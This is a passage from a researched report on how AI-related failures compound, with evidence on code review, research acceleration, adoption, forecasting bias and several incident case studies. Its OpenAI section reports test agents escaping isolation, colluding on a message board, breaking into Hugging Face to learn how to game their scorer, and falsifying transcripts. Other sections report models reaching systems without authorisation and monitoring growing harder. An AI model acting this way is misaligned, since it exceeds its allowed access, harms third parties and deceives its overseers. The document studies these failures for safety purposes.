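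### How much of the code AI writes

Step 1, in which people hand over more work, is easiest to see in software. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3 percent of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on DeepMind's own safety report. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add a finished change to the shared code) counted as autonomous. In the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote part of its work.

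"Autonomous" here means that the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A change that took three one-line prompts therefore counts as non-autonomous, just like one in which an engineer rewrote the central module by hand, so the 88 percent probably overstates how often people did much of the work. The figure is good evidence of how much people delegated to the AI but poor evidence of how closely they oversaw it, because it leaves out what happened after the AI finished. An engineer could give ten instructions and approve the result unread, or give one and then check every line.

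Even if only a small share of merge requests are autonomous, they can add up to a lot of code. If a company went from 1,000 merge requests a month to 8,000, and 11.9 percent of the 8,000 were autonomous, it would have about 950 autonomous requests a month, nearly as many as its earlier monthly total.

AI generated 25 percent of new code at Google in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in the latest count, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's production code. These percentages are hard to compare because one company may count lines and another may count changes, and firms that sell coding tools have an incentive to report high numbers. Still, the figures strongly suggest that step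 1 is happening in this industry.

### Code waiting for a reader

The volume of code is more worrying for step 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose an engineer used to spend a quarter of her week reading colleagues' code and managed to read all of it. If she read full time at the same pace, she could cover four times as much as before, which is only half of the new code. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reading faster, reading a smaller share of the code or using AI to review it.

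InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviews a product that is about 90 percent AI-written. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace no human reviewer could plausibly sustain. The team says nobody holds a complete picture of the program in their head.

Large programs outgrew any one person's understanding long before AI, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The fifty rounds are harder to interpret. The reviewer may have been thorough, or each correction may have introduced a new problem. Many rounds also add little safety if the author and reviewer share blind spots, as different models often did in the laboratory.

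Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that her team's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She noticed this after working for days on one enormous change. Her account covers only one team and appears on the website of a company that sells AI tools. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also identifies review as the industry's next bottleneck.

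A bottleneck is partly good news, though, because a queue forms only if reviewers are still checking. Complaints about review therefore suggest that many teams are still at step 2, with more work than they can check, and have not fully moved to step 3, where they let it through.

Scientists describe a similar queue. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which took part in the study, has an interest in showing that AI saves time. The backlog finding is perhaps more believable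 because it is less favorable to AI.

An untested hypothesis in a drawer does no harm, unlike an unreviewed change in a hospital's software. What matters for step 3 is how long people are willing to let work wait. Amdahl's law, which Huxiu uses to explain why faster coding need not mean much faster AI research, helps to show the pressure on them. If a task takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

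1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and reviewing and testing take the other half. Making the writing eight times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.8, and even infinitely fast writing would raise this only to 2. But if a manager combines the eightfold faster writing with halving the time for reviewing and testing, the factor is 3.2. So the better AI gets at writing code, the more a company gains by cutting the time spent on checking, whether through better tools or by looking less carefully.

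None of these sources reports how many faults reach users, which is the most important number for the argument. Estimating it would require a company to publish how much code it produces, how much of that code someone reviewed, and what share of the faults those reviewers caught.

### Is AI research getting faster?

Bales and Narayanan both assume that change will be slow enough for institutions to respond. Evidence from two leading developers is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power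 and investment.

METR spent months examining Anthropic with access to private data and reached a very different result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it.

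Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies. The evidence about Google became less clear a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI can be a major factor without speeding anything up if it mainly does work that people used to do. An executive explaining a rapid series of product launches also has less reason to be cautious than someone writing a safety report.

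If METR's estimate is right, measures that limit risk have to work faster than they used to. If a safety rule took two years to write, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in four years.

Companies may also be late to notice that they have reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a stock-market filing around the start of November, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it. Under Anthropic's policy, capabilities must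 advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. People can easily disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold of this kind, so it works poorly as a warning.

### How far AI use has spread

AI adoption looks slower outside the AI companies. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

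Nearly half of employees hardly use AI at work, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. The strongest versions of the compounding argument, such as Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, assume that nearly every institution uses AI. The surveys better fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption.

AI use varies widely between groups. Among computing and publishing firms, the Census figure is above 60 percent, and nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey used AI every day, about three times the rate among employees in general. These surveys also count users rather than the amount of work AI does. A firm where one engineer directs fifty agents counts as one business, and so does a bakery that used a chatbot once. The volume of work done by AI can therefore grow very quickly, as the amount of code per engineer did at Anthropic, while the number of businesses using AI barely changes.

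AI also affects people who never use it, through the software they rely on. A dentist who distrusts chatbots may store her patients' records in a program that an AI system mostly wrote. She would appear in a survey as a non-user, and she would not know how carefully anyone had checked the code. Adoption figures are a good guide to how many workplaces could suffer from overreliance, but they underestimate how many depend on AI.

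### Weaknesses that separate companies share

University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) introduces a November report by the university and Zurich Insurance Group. They warn that AI systems that look independent can share underlying weaknesses, so a failure could spread across many businesses and whole industries. The university's summary describes this as a possibility and gives no measured rate of shared failures. The warning supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur or how large they are.

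Insurers have good reason to study shared AI components, because one failure can produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a costly AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all 1,000 companies rely on one component with a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 companies make claims in the same year, on average once in a hundred years, and premiums set to cover the average would not cover that year's claims.

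Zurich therefore knows the problem well, but it also stands to gain from attention to it, because companies that worry about hidden dependence are more likely to buy insurance or accept higher premiums. However, an insurer that exaggerates the risk loses customers to a cheaper rival, and one that underestimates it may go bankrupt. This makes Zurich's concern somewhat more informative than a vendor's warning, though a count of how many insured firms depend on the same models, cloud providers and software would help more.

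### Do models pass their errors on to people?

Shared weaknesses would matter more if people absorbed them. Spiro (2026) tested whether they do in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro worries about an "epistemic monoculture", in which forecasters all make the model's mistakes instead of their own varied ones. For that to happen, models must have biases, different models must share them, and people must pick them up.

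For the first two conditions, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers became known between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70 percent therefore has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, with an average of 0.77. By the formula used earlier for groups of checkers, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

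The models may have memorized some of the answers during training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely cases because all three models had answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Removing those questions left the average correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

However, this measure can be high even when forecasters have done nothing wrong. If two forecasters predict a hundred coin tosses and say 50 percent every time, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both are off by half in the same direction on every toss. Some of the 0.77 must likewise come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but takes those from earlier research. The same calculation for individual Metaculus users on these questions would be a fairer comparison.

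Part of the shared error was clearly avoidable, though. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores (the average squared error, so lower is better) were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084, so people had information or judgement that all three models lacked.

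To find out whether people picked up the models' biases, Spiro followed 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The study compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd did tend to move towards what the models would later say (a correlation of 0.20). But forecasters also move towards the truth as news comes in, and so do models trained on that news. Spiro therefore estimated the two effects together:

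change in the crowd's forecast = constant + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The last number is an estimate of the models' own influence on the crowd. If the models were 10 percentage points above the crowd, the crowd would move about 0.2 points towards them, after allowing for its movement towards the right answer. This effect was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

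Spiro acknowledges that the test was weak. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, a study of this size had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80 percent chance, but the published standard error implies closer to 1,300. The result is more useful as an upper limit on the effect. Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of the gap between crowd and model, which is hard to reconcile with a crowd that was copying chatbots wholesale.

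But that limit applies to the first few months after ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasters can have relied on it much. None of the three models in the study existed yet, so the test assumes that the chatbot people could use in early 2023 had similar biases. By December 2026, the three models were several generations old. The forecasters were an unusually good group, with a strong incentive to be right. And Metaculus combines their forecasts by taking a median, which hardly moves if a few people copy an AI system. An office where everyone reads the same chatbot summary lacks this simple and effective form of damping.

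In a third test, Spiro compared the kinds of question on which people and models were too optimistic. Before ChatGPT, the patterns across five subjects were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both people and models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 points. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it would be expected to rise if people were absorbing the models' biases. The change could easily be due to chance, because the test covered only five subjects and the later period had just six health questions.

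The earlier similarity, if it is real, suggests that models learned these biases from us. Spiro worries that they might make our mistakes harder to correct. Someone who is too optimistic about a new technology might change her mind after talking to a sceptical colleague, but a model trained on the same hopeful articles she read would probably agree with her. This is plausible and resembles the overreliance that experiments have found among doctors and programmers, but Spiro's data don't test it. A better study would randomly give some forecasters AI help and check whether their errors became more alike.

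### Watching the most capable models

Some of the best evidence on oversight comes from reviews of Anthropic, because the company has let outsiders examine its safety arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR in October, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

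Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar argument. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other protections would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have serious, hidden bad goals in every situation. It also lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

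A safety case of this kind, which relies on models' limited abilities, gets weaker as models improve. This illustrates the first half of the compounding argument, because the progress that encourages people to hand over more work also removes one reason for thinking it safe to do so. Better safeguards could make up for the loss, but Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in December 2026 that monitoring advanced AI systems is getting harder.

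Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. METR had much better access for its November work on automated research, though Anthropic could still redact non-public information. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic over an earlier report, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

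There is far more material to check than people can read. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of records that contained one incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A scan for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

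At one minute per record, a person working full time would need about 77 years to read the flagged records and 4,000 years to read all of them. Anthropic therefore had little choice but to let an AI system check the work of AI systems, as step 3 describes. Scanning for web addresses first was sensible because the scan doesn't share Claude's blind spots. But the scan also excluded 98 percent of the records from closer review, so the reviewer could not catch any problems in them. The earlier search had failed for much the same reason. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR, so the outside review had proved useful before METR read any of them.

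## Case reports: failures in which several causes combined

Anthropic searched its records for incidents, but a list of incidents seldom shows how one fault led to the next. An inquiry into a single failure can, because investigators reconstruct events almost minute by minute. Two failures from before modern AI and two from 2026 show how causes combine in practice. For each, it is useful to ask which causes combined, which check failed, what stopped the spread, and whether one cause alone would have been enough.

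### The 2003 blackout

A few minutes after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the lost load at 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began in Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of a utility called FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators did not notice, because they would also have seen no alarms if the grid had been running normally. When the main computer failed, the stalled program moved to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later, a clear case of correlated errors. Technicians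 knew about the computer failures but did not tell the operators.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed, and shut down. Other organisations called the control room about odd readings, but the operators' own screens showed nothing wrong. A regional coordinator was supposed to provide a second check, but its monitoring tool was down for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic mode to fix a problem and forgotten to switch it back on. Just before 4:06 another major line overloaded, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the region.

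No single cause seems to have been enough. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which grids need to keep their voltage up. Investigators found that the grid was still within safe limits just before the first of the three lines failed, so the loss of the alarms had done no harm for 50 minutes. Grid operators also plan for losing a line. With working alarms, they would have had about an hour to act. The Task Force thought that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron (about 2.5 percent of what was eventually lost) might have prevented the cascade if done early enough.

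The cascade stopped partly because of the grid's physical design. Disturbances weakened with distance, and the densely connected high-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb them, much as members with many neighbours resist a cascade in Watts's model. Protective equipment also isolated some areas, and those with enough generation kept their power. But earlier in the cascade, similar equipment had responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and disconnected lines that might have kept working.

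ACHR News (2004) reported that the Task Force found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. The industry had known what to do, but its reliability rules were voluntary. The Task Force recommended mandatory standards, better training for operators and stronger physical and computer security, and the two governments extended its mandate by a year to follow up. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and regulators could enforce the first of them from June 2007. Enforceable standards therefore took nearly four years, even though nobody disputed that the blackout had happened and its victims were easy to identify.

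### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value before the market recovered much of the loss. The two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together, and their reports appear on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

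Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to TraderPlanet's extract from the official findings. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that it took no account of price or time.

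High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, aggressively sold about 2,000. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of volume sells 900 more. If traders pass those same contracts around five times, the volume is 50,000 and the program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers. The designers had treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but in a panic it was nearly the opposite.

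Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall from futures to shares. Over 20,000 trades were made at prices more than 60 percent away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Traders needed timely quotes to spot such mistakes, but ForexLive (2010) reports that New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities lagged by 5 to 20 seconds or more. The market-wide circuit breakers then in force, which halted trading after a very large fall, did not trip.

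A much smaller safeguard worked. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange that lists E-Minis paused trading in them automatically for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, but most were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m.

The size of the sale was not enough to cause the crash. Within the previous year, the same fund company had made a sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The selling program and the market's nervousness both differed between the two sales, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But it supports the conclusion of the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one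 culprit".

Repairs came much faster than after the blackout. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on rules to pause trading in a single share if its price moved too far, and the first of these took effect in June 2010. Exchanges also cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. By 2013 regulators had replaced the single-share pauses with price bands, outside which a share cannot trade, and had lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. The market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid spread in the United States.

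The new rules have also had side effects. On 24 August 2015 they produced nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value these funds while parts of the market kept stopping and starting. Wang and Saxena's simulated market similarly suggests that a badly chosen stop-loss can cause problems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

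Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board in a shared internal service. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

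OpenAI blames a rare combination of three things. First, some of the test's tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Second, the models rarely gave up, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to join the board. Third, the agents communicated, so a discovery by one became available to all. When an agent found a way into Hugging Face and another showed that it worked, hundreds dropped other projects to join in, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

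Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part. In Wu and colleagues' model of spreading, this corresponds to q above 0.9, where q is the chance that a recipient carries on with a harmful plan. But most of these agents were already looking for a way to cheat, so the figure would be far too high for agents doing ordinary office work. The attacking agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined to help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

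A fourth cause, partly deliberate, was that OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the setup it uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems during this test.

It is hard to say whether one cause would have been enough. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But individual agents made several of the crucial discoveries, so a single agent might have managed part of the attack. Without the impossible tasks, most of the agents would probably have had much less reason to look for a way out.

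OpenAI also found something close to a feedback loop in the models' training. Agents that cheated or probed their surroundings sometimes earned a reward, and training made this behaviour more common. The internal model was in training while earlier agents were using message boards and reaching the internet without permission. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. This loop could run entirely inside one company and, unlike the loop in steps 4 and 5, did not depend on public trust.

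There had been warnings for weeks.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
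| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

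The repair after the crash held for about two days, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different weakness. The monitoring worked on 27 June, and the failure that day was in human judgement. Someone looked at strange activity, found that it came from a test of hacking ability and concluded that it could continue. That was understandable, since agents in such a test are supposed to behave like hackers. Judgement also failed before Three Mile Island, when an engineer's warning memo was not acted on.

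The attack faded on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because the stolen material did little to help the agents fool the scorer. No safeguard at OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI noticed nothing until a week later, when agents were breaking into its own infrastructure. By then they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The damage was serious for Hugging Face but far from systemic.

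OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and expanded automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. Security staff must now pause an experiment if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. The company says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That claim benefits from hindsight, but the new rule for pausing directly addresses the mistake of 27 June.

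Step 3 of the compounding argument also applied to the investigation itself. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and because it had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently only as small experiments.

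OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information, but it did not pay for the work. According to The Decoder, Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model themselves, which METR now considers necessary for a proper root-cause investigation.

### The outages of November 2026

The last case is a week of outages that many people took to be one event. In the preceding months, AI had been finding software flaws faster than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

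The rise in attacks was reported later than the rise in patching. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record rates of patching but no comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

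These statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses more quickly and cheaply. If so, the newly discovered flaws that everyone was hurrying to fix were not yet the main way attackers got in. The hurry may still have been sensible, because attackers can study a published patch to learn about the flaw it fixes, but it was mainly a response to attacks that people expected.

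*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations for the outages of 11 to 17 November.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov | Microsoft | Failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network malfunction after the installation of a router |
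| 16 Nov | United Airlines | System outage, no cause given |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 Nov | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 Nov | Marriott | Technical issue |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, later attributed to security patches |

Only the NSA outage has a documented link to AI. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems at the agency had failed to restart after the patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who said the same. These statements are good evidence of what officials believed, but much weaker evidence of what caused the outage than an engineering report would be.

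Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, relays a *Washington Sun* report, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA and bank executives privately told Congress the recent outages came from rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, quotes senior Democrats who also blamed the pace of patching, at least in part. Clayton agreed that patching had sped up but testified that the incidents were unrelated. The government and the affected companies found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

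Both sides could be partly right, because faster patching can produce more outages without any outage causing another. If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, a company that installs 100 a month will have a bad outage about every ten months, and a company that installs 1,000 will have about one a month. If its staff also test less carefully to keep up and the failure rate doubles, it will have about two a month. Outages at different companies would then cluster in time, much as unrelated firms go bankrupt together in a recession.

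Chance could also explain much of the cluster. If newsworthy outages happened independently at an average of two a week, the chance of seven or more in any given week would be about 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 21 percent. Journalists also look harder once a pattern seems to be forming. A sign-in problem on Marriott's website might have attracted little notice in a quieter week.

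The week's most disruptive outage has the best-documented explanation, which does not involve AI. L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA told Congress a technician forced the installation through on 13 November, despite trouble caused by a flawed fibre optic line. The router set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the government stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports 16,000 cancelled flights.

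L3Harris emphasises different causes. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor blamed two incompatible types of router, a clash made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. L3Harris has an obvious reason to prefer this account to one in which its technician forced the installation. In either account, several things had to go wrong together. The clearest sign is that L3Harris had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic.

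There had been a warning here too, since a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. Backup communications lines, the usual protection, did not help because the flood of messages affected them as well as the primary lines. Controllers contained the danger by keeping aircraft on the ground, a crude but effective form of damping that caused a very expensive delay. L3Harris has put temporary protections in place and asked the router's manufacturer for a software change.

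The week also shows a little of step 4. Conspiracy theories spread online. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI might have been responsible, then told Congress he was 98 percent confident that no foreign adversary was responsible. The two statements are compatible, but they would have left many viewers confused. None of these reports measured whether public trust fell or whether distrust slowed any repair. Mullin planned to ask companies to warn their customers before large upgrades, so the confusion may have led to a modest improvement.

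Officials also said they had seen no sign of attackers exploiting the time that patching took. Such attacks would have created a feedback loop, with more attacks leading to more urgent patching and so more outages. In the shorter chain that was documented, AI found flaws, people rushed to fix them, and at least one system did not restart.

### The failures nobody writes up

Case reports of this kind suffer from selection bias, because failures that end harmlessly are rarely investigated. If alarms fail but an operator notices and the power stays on, there is unlikely to be an inquiry. Suppose two safeguards fail at the same time on 1,000 occasions, and 999 of these end harmlessly. The inquiry into the one disaster will correctly report that two safeguards failed together. Someone who reads only about disasters would find this combination every time and could easily conclude that it usually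 leads to disaster, when it does so once in a thousand times.

Investigators add to the problem because they work backwards. The longer they look, the more contributing causes they find, and few can test what would have happened without each one. The best evidence comes from near-identical events that ended well, such as the fund company's earlier sale and the thousands of uneventful router upgrades. In OpenAI's test, most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board. These comparisons suggest that ordinary systems keep most faults from spreading, even serious ones.

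But danger can also go unreported. OpenAI did not publish its account of the May and June warnings until after the July break-in. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident. Some harmful failures have probably gone unnoticed, and a slow loss of skill or trust would not produce a dramatic event to investigate.

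To estimate how often small failures combine into large ones, researchers would need companies to report the failures they stopped from spreading and how many systems they were running at the time. Someone would then have to analyse the reports, which the American nuclear regulator failed to do before Three Mile Island.

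## What experts and official bodies conclude

Officials have to decide what to do about AI failures that might combine before they have a complete record of near misses. Financial regulators have a head start because they have been studying how trouble at one firm brings down others since the 2008 crisis. In 2025 and 2026, several of them applied that experience to AI. They describe plausible mechanisms in some detail but rarely say how strong those mechanisms are.

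### Five old weaknesses in finance

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Board's scientific committee, starts from five weaknesses that made finance fragile long before AI.

| Weakness | How it works | How AI could worsen it |
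|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank lends money for years but must repay depositors on demand | News of a flaw in an AI system sets off a rush to withdraw |
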